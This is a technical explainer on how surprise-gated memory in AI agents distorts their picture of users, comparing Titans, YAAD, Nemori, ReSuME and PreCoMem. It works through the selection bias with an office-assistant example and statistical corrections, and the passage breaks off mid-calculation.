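# How surprise-driven memory distorts an AI agent's picture of its users

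## What does it mean for an AI agent to remember by surprise?

A language model agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to act over many steps. It may read mail, edit files and book rooms, often for the same person over months. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a user. An agent that serves someone for that long needs a user model, which is whatever in its notes or the language model's weights shapes its expectations of what the user wants and does. Much of a user model has to come from memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term user-centric memory for the facts, past interactions and preferences of a particular user that an agent carries from one session to the next.

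Some agents choose what to remember by surprise, meaning how far an event departs from what the system predicted. A surprise-gated memory stores an event, or stores it in more detail, only if its surprise is high enough. Such a memory keeps little about a request the user makes every morning and more about one she has made only once in a year. Whether this is a sensible way to limit what is stored or a source of error depends largely on how the agent later uses the memory.

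### Why an agent cannot keep everything in view

A language model can take into account at one moment only what fits in its context window, which developers measure in tokens, or fragments of words. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). That is roughly 2,500 pages, since Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. An office agent could still fill the window in ten working days if it handled fifty requests a day and each used 2,000 tokens, including the documents and tool results it pulled in.

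Each new conversation begins blank, however large the window, which is the starting point for *CALMem* (2026), a design for conversational memory. Providers also charge for the tokens in the window each time the model reads them. At Fable 5.1's list price of $10 per million input tokens, reading a full million-token window once costs $10, before any discount for repeated text. Reading the about 750 tokens that CALMem retrieves per turn would cost less than a cent.

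Whether models read very long inputs well is less settled. *Context Rot*, a report by Chroma, which sells retrieval databases, tested 18 models from 2025 and showed that their performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 could keep its attention on a long task over millions of tokens, and that it did better work when it could consult notes it had written itself. So the reading problem may be shrinking. But notes hold only a selection of the information, so an agent that depends on them also depends on the rule used to choose what to write down.

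### Where the selection happens

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The system can lose events when it writes, keeps or retrieves records, and again if it replays those records in training.

At the writing stage, a program decides whether to record an event. This is the most obvious place for a surprise gate. For example, *Endogenous and Exogenous Memory for World Action Models* (2026) describes a memory for models that predict video and choose actions. The memory stores an observation only if the prediction error passes a threshold, because most observations are predictable from the history.

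A system may later merge, summarise or delete what it wrote to memory. In one set-up in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026), the model replaces the oldest messages with a summary when the window fills. The originals remain searchable, but the agent sees them again only if it searches. Repeated summarising also introduces a bias, because each round discards details that occur rarely. In Du's illustration, a user tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. After a week of fifty interactions a day and three rounds of summary, that instruction has probably vanished. Summarising, the ordinary alternative to surprise-gated memory, can therefore lose exactly the events that a surprise gate would save.

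Retrieval selects again by picking a few records for the current task. Some systems rank records partly by an importance score that the model itself assigns. If striking events score higher, the agent will get a skewed sample even from a complete archive. Finally, replay means training a model again on stored experience. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) cites a method called Curious Replay, which uses a model's training loss to decide which experiences to repeat. Selection during replay changes the model's weights, which are much harder to inspect than a file of notes.

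### A thousand requests to send a message

In an invented example, a language model agent working as an office assistant handles 1,000 requests from one user to send a message. She wants to check the draft first in 970 of them, and in the other 30 she says to send it at once.

The base rate of something is how often it happens among all events, stored or not. Here it is 97 per cent for checking and 3 per cent for immediate sending. A routine event is one the system expected, such as this user's usual request to see the draft. An anomaly is one that is rare for this user, whether or not it means anything. The assistant cannot tell from rarity alone whether her thirty immediate sends were real emergencies, messages too trivial to check, or messages she sent on afternoons when she was in a hurry.

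### Four ways to measure surprise

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions from neuroscience, psychology and machine learning. Some measure a mismatch with a prediction, and some measure how much a belief changes. Others estimate the chance that the environment has shifted or account for the observer's confidence. Designers of agent memory mostly use surprisal, prediction error, Bayesian surprise and novelty measured by dissimilarity.

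**Surprisal** is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ P(event | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the assistant has learned its user's habits and assigns a probability of 0.97 to a request to check the draft. That request has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.97, or about 0.04 bits. An order to send at once, with a probability of 0.03, has a surprisal of about 5.06 bits, roughly 115 times as much. With almost any threshold between those two values, the assistant would store every order to send at once and no requests to check the draft.

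**Prediction error** is the gap between an estimate and what the system then observes. It suits quantities such as meeting lengths. If the assistant predicts a 30-minute meeting and the meeting lasts 50, the error is 20 minutes. In Modirshanechi and colleagues' classification, a measure of this kind uses only the single estimate and ignores how uncertain that estimate was, so the error is the same for a user whose meetings always overrun wildly and for one whose meetings never do. Prediction error has a long history in theories of learning. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) uses the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning as a main example. In that model, an animal's association between a signal and an outcome changes in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the animal's expectation, so the animal learns nothing from a fully predicted event.

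**Bayesian surprise** measures how much an observation changes a model's beliefs. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, proposed the idea, and Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, gave it the form most people now use. The observer starts with a prior, a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world. After the data D arrive, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, P(M | D). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the two:

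Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) · log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If the posterior equals the prior, the surprise is zero, however improbable the data were.

A system that uses **novelty by dissimilarity** compares each new event with its memory and stores the event if nothing there is close enough, so it needs no prediction. It usually turns each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the distance between lists. Barto and colleagues distinguish novelty from surprise because an event can be unexpected without being new. The user's thirtieth order to send at once is still improbable, but the assistant has seen twenty-nine like it. A strict novelty filter might keep one example of each kind of request and drop the other 998 as near-duplicates.

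### How the measures come apart

The standard illustration is television static. It is the dullest programme on television, yet it carries the most information in the technical sense, because nobody can predict which pixels will be black and which white. Baldi calls this the "white snow" paradox. Every frame of static has very high surprisal, but its Bayesian surprise is large only at the onset, when the viewer discovers that something is wrong with the set. A few seconds later the viewer expects random pixels, so seeing more of them no longer changes the viewer's beliefs.

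Each random twelve-digit reference number in office work carries nearly 40 bits of surprisal, about eight times as much as the order to send at once, but the assistant learns nothing about the user from it. Gorlo and colleagues faced the same problem with robot cameras, because leaves rustling in the wind would always produce high prediction error in a system that worked on raw pixels. They instead measured surprise on features from a video model that largely ignore such noise.

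Surprisal and Bayesian surprise also disagree in a less obvious way in the example of the thousand requests. Suppose the assistant is estimating how often the user will want a message sent at once. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and updates by Bayes' theorem. If the first request is to send at once, its surprisal is 1 bit and its Bayesian surprise is about 0.28 bits. After the assistant has counted all 1,000 requests, another request to send at once has a higher surprisal, about 5 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is only about 0.02 bits because one more case hardly changes the estimate after so much evidence. Baldi showed that, for simple yes-or-no data, the Bayesian surprise of each new observation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far.

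Bayesian surprise still distinguishes anomalies from routine requests in the long run. One more request to check the draft, at that same point, yields only about 0.00002 bits. The anomaly scores nearly a thousand times higher, a wider margin than surprisal gives. A memory that uses Bayesian surprise with a fixed threshold would eventually store neither kind of request, but if the threshold adjusted to recent scores, it would keep storing the anomalies. So Bayesian surprise filters out static but does not restore the habit to the agent's memory.

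How much the choice of measure matters depends on the model behind it. In the simple Gaussian model that Gorlo and colleagues use, surprisal and Bayesian surprise rank events the same way. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, a study of how unpredictable sounds seem to listeners, the two rose and fell together almost moment by moment (a correlation above 0.9), but surprisal predicted the listeners' overall ratings much better.

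### Surprising to which predictor?

Every prediction-based measure of surprise depends on both the event and the predictor. Under Itti and Baldi's definition, the same data may carry different amounts of surprise for two observers, or for one observer at different times.

Which events count as anomalies depends on the predictor. A language model with no notes about a user predicts roughly what people in general do. Suppose nine in ten people tell their assistants to send messages straight away, but this user usually asks to check a draft first. Under that model, her request to check a draft has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, and her order to send at once has only 0.15. The gate would then record her habit and skip her exceptions. Once the assistant has notes on her or has trained on her history, its predictions shift towards what she does, and her orders to send at once become the more surprising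 events. The same gate with the same threshold might therefore consistently record her preference for checking drafts in the first week and then stop recording it.

Both predictors are useful. Comparing a user with people in general shows what is distinctive about her, while comparing her with her own past shows departures from habit. But a store of "surprising events" is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison produced it and when, since the predictor keeps changing. Habits are an added difficulty because they emerge only across days, not in any single event. For this reason, *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (2026) keeps recurring behaviour in a separate layer from recent events.

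### The case for surprise, and the worry

The argument for storing surprises is strong, and it starts from redundancy. If the assistant already predicts that the user will want to see the draft, a 971st note saying so seems to add nothing. Du calls storing every interaction verbatim "tempting and almost always wrong", and says that "redundant confirmations", small talk and repeated greetings are noise that makes later searches less precise. Gorlo and colleagues add that a robot which stores an episode at fixed intervals fills its memory with scenes in which nothing new happens, and may still miss a brief, important event that falls between two recordings. In the example of 1,000 requests, the thirty orders to send at once make up 3 per cent of the events but 78 per cent of the total surprisal. If a designer has room for only thirty records, those thirty seem the natural choice.

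However, a predictable event is redundant only to someone who has the predictor as well as the store, and so can read each missing record as "she did the usual thing". Du describes memory as an attempt to keep a sufficient statistic of the agent's history, a summary that loses nothing the agent needs for choosing well. The two totals, 970 and 30, would be sufficient for estimating how often this user wants to check her drafts, but thirty vivid notes about immediate sending, without the totals, would not. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, make a similar point about people, borrowing from the linguist Janet Pierrehumbert. They write that how often something happens does not determine how often it turns up in memory, because what people store depends on what they attended to and what seemed relevant.

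Surprise-gated memory raises two concerns. The first is that anomalies gain too much weight. An assistant that searches its memory for how a user likes her messages sent, and finds mostly orders to send at once, may mistake these exceptions for her preference and send a draft she would have wanted to read first. The second is that the details of her routine are lost, such as which phrases she tends to soften, which clients she checks twice, and how long she usually takes to reply. An accurate count would fix the first problem but not the second, since a count of 970 doesn't record any of the corrections she made.

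## How do current memory systems measure surprise and act on it?

Memory systems that use surprise differ most in how they handle an event they expected. Titans, a neural network design from Google, adjusts its memory slightly. Nemori, a memory for conversational agents, adds no new fact. ReSuME, which monitors a language model's internal activity, writes nothing. PreCoMem, a newer memory for long dialogues, raises its confidence in the entry that the event confirms. These systems would therefore keep quite different records of a user who checks 970 of 1,000 messages before they go out.

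### Titans: surprise as a gradient

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a language model that contains a second, smaller network as its long-term memory. The small network keeps learning while the model is in use, so its memories sit in its weights. For each token the model computes two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The memory M should return v when it receives k, and its error is the squared distance between what it returns and v:

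ℓ(M; x) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The surprise of a token is the gradient of this error, which is the direction and steepness with which the error changes as the memory's weights change. If the memory already returns something close to v, the gradient is small. The simplest rule moves the weights against the gradient, with θₜ setting the size of the step:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

This is a form of prediction error, so a run of random reference numbers could keep producing large gradients indefinitely. The model has some protection because it computes θₜ separately for each token and can learn to take smaller steps on input that contains nothing useful.

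*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a post on Google's research blog, gives two examples. In the first, the memory already leads the model to expect an animal word, and the next word is "cat". The gradient is low, so the model can "safely skip" storing the word. In the second, the model is summarising a financial report when it meets a picture of a banana peel. The gradient is very high, so the model prioritises the picture for long-term storage.

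The full rule adds momentum and forgetting:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here S carries surprise over from earlier tokens. The model sets ηₜ near 0 to drop past surprise, for instance when the topic changes, and near 1 to keep it. The forgetting term αₜ ranges from 0, which keeps the whole memory, to 1, which clears it. Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the gradient can become tiny soon after a big surprise, and the memory may miss important information that follows. They compare momentum to how people remember a whole episode that began with a shock.

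For example, a memory might hold a single number, the expected length of a user's meetings, and move it a tenth of the way towards each new value. If it holds 30 minutes and a meeting lasts 50, the estimate moves to 32. An all-day workshop of 480 minutes would move it from 30 to 75. With ηₜ at one half, momentum then adds another 22.5 minutes at the next step, however long the next meeting is. Momentum therefore prolongs the workshop's effect, but only θₜ could give extra weight to the meetings that follow.

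Google's remark about skipping is also imprecise, because the equations contain no threshold. An expected word still changes the weights a little, and these small changes add up. Suppose the office assistant's memory stores one number that estimates how often its user sends a message at once, counting each check as 0 and each immediate send as 1. When the number is 0.03, each of the 970 checks lowers it in proportion to an error of 0.03, and each of the 30 immediate sends raises it in proportion to an error of 0.97. The errors total 29.1 in each direction, so with small steps and no forgetting, the number settles near the true base rate of 3 per cent.

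Suppose a designer adds a gate that ignores errors below 0.1. The checks then stop lowering the estimate whenever it is under 0.1, so it hovers just below that level, at about three times the true rate. The estimate is distorted because the gate discards small updates, not because surprising events cause larger ones.

### Why outliers dominate, and what YAAD changes

With squared error, one large miss can outweigh many small ones. The workshop overran the estimate by 450 minutes and the ordinary meeting by 20, so the workshop pulls the estimate 22.5 times as hard. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) discuss this sensitivity to outliers in *It's All Connected* as part of MIRAS, a framework for designing Titans-style memories. In MIRAS, a designer chooses the memory's structure, the error it minimises, how it retains old content and how it learns. They found that almost all existing designs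 minimise either squared error or a simple similarity score.

One of their alternatives, YAAD, uses the Huber loss, which statisticians developed to limit the influence of outliers. For an error a and a cut-off δ, it is

H(a) = ½a² if |a| ≤ δ

H(a) = δ(|a| − ½δ) if |a| > δ

The pull on the memory still grows with the error up to the cut-off, δ, and stays fixed at δ beyond it. With δ at 30 minutes, the workshop would move the estimate from 30 to 33 minutes instead of 75, while the 50-minute meeting would still move it to 32. YAAD can vary the cut-off with the context. Behrouz and colleagues describe this as a coping mechanism, by analogy with the idea that people may fail to store the details of extreme events.

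The cap creates its own bias when the rare events are real. If δ is 0.1 in the example of immediate sends, each of the 30 sends can pull on the estimate with a force of only 0.1. The estimate then settles near 0.003, a tenth of the true rate, so the assistant would learn the user's habit but almost nothing about the exceptions.

Google's blog post presents the banana peel as something to prioritise, and YAAD as a way to avoid overreacting to a single typo in a large document. Both the peel and the typo produce large errors, so the size of an error is not enough to determine which one matters.

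### An independent rebuild of Titans

Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans beat other modern recurrent models, and also beat Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, when both had the same context window. They tested versions with 170 to 760 million parameters, which is small for a language model. For *Titans Revisited* (2025), Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt the design from its description because Google had not published the code. They had to decide several details that the description left open, such as whether the model should make predictions from every chunk of the input or only the last.

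The rebuilt Titans roughly matched a conventional baseline at guessing masked words in news articles, with an accuracy of 5.5 per cent against 5.6 and a slightly better F1 score. It did worse than an established system at recommending the next film to a viewer. Di Nepi and colleagues mainly blame chunking, which splits the input into short pieces and limits attention to one piece at a time.

In the film test, removing the memory lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.44 to 0.34. This score is higher when the right film appears nearer the top of the list. A version with the memory alone also forecast electrical transformer temperatures slightly better than two standard models. Both comparisons tested the memory as a whole, so they show that having one is useful, but not that surprise is the right way to update it.

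Di Nepi and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to learning about a user. They froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy and F1 had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and performance slowly got worse with further passes. They suggest that the frozen parts may have been giving the memory keys and values that no longer suited it. They also acknowledge that their version was lightweight and did not reach the original paper's forecasting scores, so the result is weak evidence against a large, well-tuned Titans. It is still unclear how much such a memory could learn about one person after training.

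### Nemori: storing what a prediction missed

Ma, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *What Deserves Memory*, built Nemori to work with written records, so a developer can read what it has kept. It needs no training of its own. An ordinary language model carries out each step in response to prompts:

1. The system collects messages, twenty at a time by default, and the model sorts them into episodes by topic.
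2. The model rewrites each episode as a third-person account with a title of 10 to 20 words. If the episode continues an earlier one, the model merges the two.
3. The system searches its store of facts for up to ten that resemble the new episode.
4. Given only the title and those facts, the model predicts what happened in the conversation.
5. The model compares its prediction with the original messages and extracts the facts that the prediction missed or got wrong.

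Nemori's model describes in words what its prediction missed, without computing a numerical surprise score, and that missing content goes into the fact store. The guiding assumption is that anything the system can predict is redundant.

If the office assistant ran on Nemori, the user's first request to check a draft would probably produce a fact such as "the user wants to review messages before sending". Later predictions would include that fact, so later requests to check would add nothing. The first order to send at once would probably produce a fact too, and the next twenty-nine might add little beyond names and dates. The store could then hold one line for the habit and one for the exception, with no record that the user had asked to check drafts 970 times.

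The model writes the title from the episode itself, so a title such as "User reviews draft to supplier before sending" already reveals the habit. The model could then predict the habit with no fact about it in the store, find nothing missing, and never write it down. This is an inference from the design, which Ma and colleagues did not test.

Nemori also keeps an account of every episode, routine or not, and only the fact store is selective. When the agent answers a question, it retrieves ten episode accounts and twenty facts, along with the original messages for the two closest episodes. The evidence for the habit therefore stays in memory, but the agent sees only the episodes that the search returns.

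### What Nemori's tests measure

The main test of the prediction step used LoCoMo, a set of ten long dialogues with 1,540 questions. Ma and colleagues had the system answer using only the fact store, and compared facts extracted by prediction with facts extracted directly from each episode. A language model judged the answers. With gpt-4o-mini, the prediction method scored 65.0 out of 100 and direct extraction scored 52.0. With gpt-4.1-mini, the scores were 74.9 and 65.5.

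That is a large gain, but the two methods used different prompts. For direct extraction, Ma and colleagues told the model to keep only facts likely to hold for six months and listed kinds of fact to look for, including habits, workflows and schedules. The prediction method's prompt had no such list. The gain was also largest on questions about time, where scores with gpt-4o-mini rose from 33.3 to 57.9. Dates are hard to predict from a title, so a system that records what its predictions missed tends to record dates. The test therefore shows more about recalling particular facts than about recognising what a person usually does.

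Letting the system use the episode accounts as well as the facts raised its score from 65.0 to 73.0 with gpt-4o-mini and from 74.9 to 80.8 with gpt-4.1-mini. Ma and colleagues also fed Nemori's facts, in place of the raw messages, to two other memory systems. This cut storage by 45 to 64 per cent and kept average scores within 4 per cent of their previous levels. But on questions about time, the score of one of those systems, A-MEM, fell from 54.2 to 33.6 with gpt-4o-mini.

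A second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, has 500 conversations of about 105,000 tokens each. Here the comparison was with a model that read the whole conversation.

| Question type | Model | Whole conversation | Nemori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | gpt-4o-mini | 6.7 | 46.7 |
| Preference | gpt-4.1-mini | 16.7 | 86.7 |
| Knowledge update | gpt-4o-mini | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Knowledge update | gpt-4.1-mini | 76.9 | 79.5 |

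The strong preference results count against any claim that surprise-based selection is generally bad at learning what users want. But the benchmark tests "single-session" preferences, which the user reveals within one conversation and the agent must use later. That suits a system that stores new facts. Working out a preference from hundreds of small choices would be a different task.

On knowledge updates, where a newer fact replaces an older one, Nemori did worse than giving the model the full conversation when the weaker model was used, and slightly better when the stronger one was used. Both models are now old, so the deficit may not appear in current systems.

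### When a new fact replaces an old one

Nemori compares each new fact with up to five similar stored ones. The model can add the fact as a separate entry, merge it with an existing one, or declare a conflict. After a conflict, the system deletes the old entry and stores the new one. Ma and colleagues' prompt makes adding the default and labels conflict "VERY RARE", for direct contradictions about the same attribute. Their example is a user listed as living in Beijing in one entry and Shanghai in the other.

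The rule works well for addresses, because a person who moves to Shanghai has usually stopped living in Beijing. It works less well for habits. "The user wants to check drafts" and "the user wants messages sent at once" might look like a contradiction about one attribute, although both are true on different days. If the model treated them as conflicting, a single request could erase the only fact recording a habit of 970 requests. If it followed the default, it would keep both facts, but without counts. When the model later answers questions, Ma and colleagues prompt it to prefer the most recent memory if memories disagree, so a recent exception could still override the habit.

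We don't know how often this would happen. Turning off the merging and conflict rules changed LoCoMo scores by less than one point, which Ma and colleagues attribute to how few facts change in the benchmark. LoCoMo therefore barely tests the rule.

### Memory triggered by reconstruction error

Nemori prompts a language model to make an explicit prediction, whereas *Episodic Memory from Compression Boundaries in Latent Representation Space* proposes using a signal from inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, compresses those activations into a small number of active features and uses those features to approximate the originals. If trained on routine activity, it should approximate routine activations well and unfamiliar ones badly.

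The memory system ReSuME measures surprise by the rebuilding error. It normalises the error to account for how activations usually vary together, and saves a conversational turn only if the result exceeds a threshold. In tests on long dialogues, the measure separated routine turns from critical ones and from turns unlike anything in the routine data. With the same memory budget, ReSuME also outperformed systems that used importance rules or measured novelty by dissimilarity.

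Like the robot memory of Gorlo and colleagues, this system uses a true gate. It stores nothing from a turn below the threshold, and it has no equivalent of Titans' small adjustments to make up for the loss. As with other surprise gates, what it saves about a particular user depends on whether it learned what is routine from conversations in general or from that user's own history. It also measures something closer to novelty than to a failed prediction.

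### PreCoMem: expected events as evidence

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, use surprise to choose the kind of update, so low surprise also has a consequence. Their memory consists of short statements about the user, which they call beliefs, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate archive holds the original exchanges. For each new message, the system retrieves up to ten beliefs and computes

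S = ρ × (½ d_sem + ½ d_conf)

The first distance, d_sem, measures how much the message differs in meaning from the retrieved beliefs. For the second, d_conf, a separate language-inference model estimates the probability that the message contradicts each retrieved belief, and the system takes the highest. The factor ρ measures how concentrated the search results are. If the search returns ten equally weak matches, ρ is near 0 and the system treats the mismatch as unreliable.

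The score then leads to one of three updates:

- At 0.2 or below, the system raises its confidence in the beliefs that the message supports.
- Between 0.2 and 0.6, it writes a tentative hypothesis, with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7. Repeated support can raise this to 0.8, at which point the hypothesis becomes a fact. Without support, a guess about the user fades and disappears, but the system can protect a hypothesis about something the user explicitly said or did.
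- Above 0.6, it records the new observation as a fact with a confidence of 0.85 and lowers its confidence in the beliefs that the observation contradicts.

For the office assistant, each request to check a draft would normally strengthen the belief that the user likes to check. An order to send at once might lead the system to hypothesize that she sometimes skips the check, which would be about right. But if the same order scored 0.7 for surprise and the system judged the contradiction to be total, confidence in the habit would drop from, say, 0.95 to 0.47. The system would store the exception with a confidence of 0.85. Since the search multiplies relevance by confidence, the exception would then tend to rank above the habit until further requests to check restored confidence in the habit.

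Confidence is also a poor substitute for a count of confirmations. If each confirmation closes a fifth of the gap between the current confidence and 1, a belief that starts at 0.8 reaches 0.98 after ten confirmations and is practically at 1 after 970. The score then separates an established habit from a guess, but it barely separates something the user has done ten times from something she has done nearly a thousand times.

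### Does reinforcing the routine help?

Zhong and colleagues report that 56.2 per cent of turns led to reinforcement, 27.4 per cent to a hypothesis and 16.4 per cent to a correction. When they kept those proportions but assigned the updates at random, accuracy fell by about 12 points on LoCoMo and 11 on LongMemEval-S. So the benefit depends on matching each update to the evidence, as well as on having three kinds of update.

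They also removed each kind in turn and tested the system on their own benchmark of synthetic 350-turn conversations, in which a user's attitude gradually reverses. The full system finished at 84 per cent accuracy. It finished at 77 per cent without corrections, 72 per cent without hypotheses, and 54 per cent without reinforcement, so reinforcing what the system already expected mattered most.

On AMemGym, a benchmark from another group, removing reinforcement also hurt overall accuracy more than either of the other removals, though the differences were smaller. Overall accuracy fell from 0.458 to 0.418. Accuracy on facts that had stayed the same fell from 0.762 to 0.704, and accuracy on facts that had just changed fell further, from 0.704 to 0.586. Reinforcement matters for changed facts because a new preference also becomes established through repetition, so an agent that ignores confirmations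 will be slow to notice that an exception has become routine.

Nemori scored 0.385 on AMemGym, against 0.368 for the same language model with no memory system, according to figures that Zhong and colleagues took from the benchmark's developers. Its advantage on single-session preferences evidently did not carry over to a test in which the user's circumstances kept changing. The preference scores also come from only 30 questions in LongMemEval-S, so Nemori's 46.7 per cent corresponds to 14 correct answers.

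PreCoMem's formula is hard to reconcile with its reported behaviour. Even for a maximally surprising message, the score can pass 0.6 only if ρ does. With ten retrieved beliefs, this requires one or two of them to hold at least four-fifths of the total search score. Ten beliefs about the same user's habits would rarely differ that much in relevance. Yet the system made corrections on about one turn in six, so the working version may widen the gaps between search scores before computing ρ. A memory built from the formula alone might make almost no corrections.

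### How importance differs from surprise

An older approach rates memories by importance instead of surprise. Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Park and colleagues that used language models to simulate human behaviour, gave each memory an importance score and included that score when ranking memories for retrieval. Approving the payroll on the last Friday of the month is important but expected, while a mistyped reference number is surprising but may not matter. Scoring by importance could therefore preserve the payroll routine that a surprise gate would drop, but it might also discard hundreds of small, dull choices that together show how someone likes to work.

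Ma and colleagues criticise importance scores for building in the designer's intuition, and they present prediction error as an alternative that comes from the data. But their own system, Nemori, selects by both surprise and importance. When the model lists what its prediction missed, the prompt also tells it to keep facts that will stay true and be useful later, and to ignore passing emotions and pleasantries. Nemori's results therefore cannot show how well surprise would do alone.

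### Research designs and deployed assistants

Titans, YAAD, Nemori, ReSuME and PreCoMem are all research designs. Google's post reports benchmark results for Titans and YAAD and does not mention a product. Nemori is closer to practical use because two of its four authors work at the technology company Shanda Group, and the team has released what it calls a production-grade implementation. Zhong and colleagues have also published the code for PreCoMem. Any developer could build either system into an assistant, but the published code is not evidence that anyone has.

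## Why does a store of surprises give wrong frequencies?

An event's inclusion probability is the chance that a memory stores an event of that kind. A surprise gate gives anomalies a high inclusion probability and routine events a low one, so anomalies make up a larger share of the records than of what happened. Readers can often correct for this selection bias if they know how the gate works, but not from the records alone.

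### How large is the bias?

Suppose anomalies have a base rate of p, and the memory stores an anomaly with probability a and a routine event with probability r. Stored anomalies then make up pa of all events, and stored routine events make up (1 − p)r. The anomalies' share of the store is

share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)r)

The effect is easier to see in odds, meaning the ratio of anomalies to routine events:

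odds in the store = (a / r) × odds in reality

For the office assistant, p is 0.03. Suppose its gate stores 90 per cent of the orders to send at once and 2 per cent of the requests to check a draft, perhaps because a few of the requests to check come with something odd attached. Out of 1,000 requests, the assistant stores 27 orders to send at once and about 19 requests to check. The exceptions are therefore 58 per cent of the store, although they were only 3 per cent of the requests. Here a/r is 45, and halving both probabilities would shrink the store without changing the exceptions' share of it.

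Statisticians sometimes create this imbalance on purpose. In studies of a rare disease, they may include every patient but only an equal number of healthy people, because a random sample would contain hardly any patients. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, keep each data point with a probability equal to its surprise, measured as the gap between the outcome and a rough first prediction. Under this rule, an assistant that had correctly learned the 3 per cent rate would keep about 29 of the 30 orders to send at once (97 per cent) and about 29 of the 970 requests to check (3 per cent).

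The store would split evenly for any user whose rate the assistant had learned correctly, whether 3 per cent or 20. With this kind of gate, then, a good predictor contains the base rate, but the mix of cases in the store does not reflect it. Fithian and Hastie correct for the selection by adding the predictor's log-odds back at the end, and the variance of their estimate is only twice that of an estimate from the full data. A random sample of 58 requests would contain fewer than two orders to send at once on average, and an estimate from it would have about 17 times the full-data variance. Sampling by surprise is an efficient way to study rare events, provided that somebody corrects for the selection afterwards.

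### The same records, read two ways

Suppose the assistant is choosing between two hypotheses: that the user waives her review 3 per cent of the time, or 50 per cent of the time. A naive reader treats the 46 records as a fair sample and compares how probable they are under each:

27 ln(0.50 / 0.03) + 19 ln(0.50 / 0.97) ≈ 76 − 13 = 63

The result favours 50 per cent, the wrong answer, by about 63 natural-log units, or odds of more than 10²⁷ to 1.

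A reader who models the gate asks what share of the store each hypothesis predicts. If she waived review 3 per cent of the time, orders to send at once would make up 58 per cent of the store. If she waived it half the time, they would make up 98 per cent. The comparison becomes

27 ln(0.582 / 0.978) + 19 ln(0.418 / 0.022) ≈ −14 + 56 = 42

This time the evidence favours 3 per cent by about 42 units. If the reader also knew that 1,000 requests had come in, the margin would grow to about 479 units, because a user who waived review half the time should have left about 460 records instead of 46.

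More data misleads the naive reader further, because each stored record adds an average of about 1.4 units of support to the wrong hypothesis. With 46 records, the usual 95 per cent interval for the waiver rate is 44 to 73 per cent. After 10,000 requests, with about 464 records, it is 54 to 63 per cent. The interval is narrowing around 58 per cent, although the true rate is 3 per cent.

Surveys have the same problem. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with official records. One typically had 25,000 respondents and the other 2,700. Both overestimated how many adults had received a first dose, but the larger survey's error averaged 37 per cent and the smaller one's 14 per cent.

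The assistant's missing records are "not missing at random", to use a term from *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026). Whether the memory kept a request depends on whether the user asked to see the draft, which is what the reader wants to know. An analyst who leaves this selection out of the model generally gets a biased estimate and a misleading margin of error.

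A language model may be a naive reader. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of biased coin flips. The models broadly updated as Bayes' theorem requires, and the flips in the prompt outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. An agent whose prompt contains thirty vivid exceptions might therefore give too little weight to a one-line warning that exceptions are over-represented, although the study did not test warnings about selection. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), however, found that without reasoning, the models it tested diverged from correct Bayesian beliefs after only a few experiments. A model that reasons step by step could do the calculation above, but only if it had the values of a and r.

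People make some allowance for selection when they know about it. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, participants who saw a set of similar examples generalised from them more cautiously if they believed someone had picked the examples deliberately than if the examples seemed random.

### Correcting the counts

The simplest correction divides the odds in the store by a/r. This works for estimating a single rate, but it can go wrong when estimating what a rate depends on. Fithian and Hastie invent a case where eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. When a model too simple to represent that difference is fitted to the whole population, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about four. When the same model is fitted to equal numbers of sick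 and healthy people and then corrected, it estimates that oatmeal cuts the odds by more than half. The balanced sample gives far more influence to people whose risk was too small to matter in the first fit. An assistant could similarly misjudge when its user skips her review, even after correcting its estimate of how often she does.

Inverse-probability weighting is more robust. It counts each record as one divided by its inclusion probability, so that the record also stands in for similar events that the memory dropped. An order to send at once counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11 requests, and a request to check counts as 1/0.02, or 50. Using the expected numbers of records,

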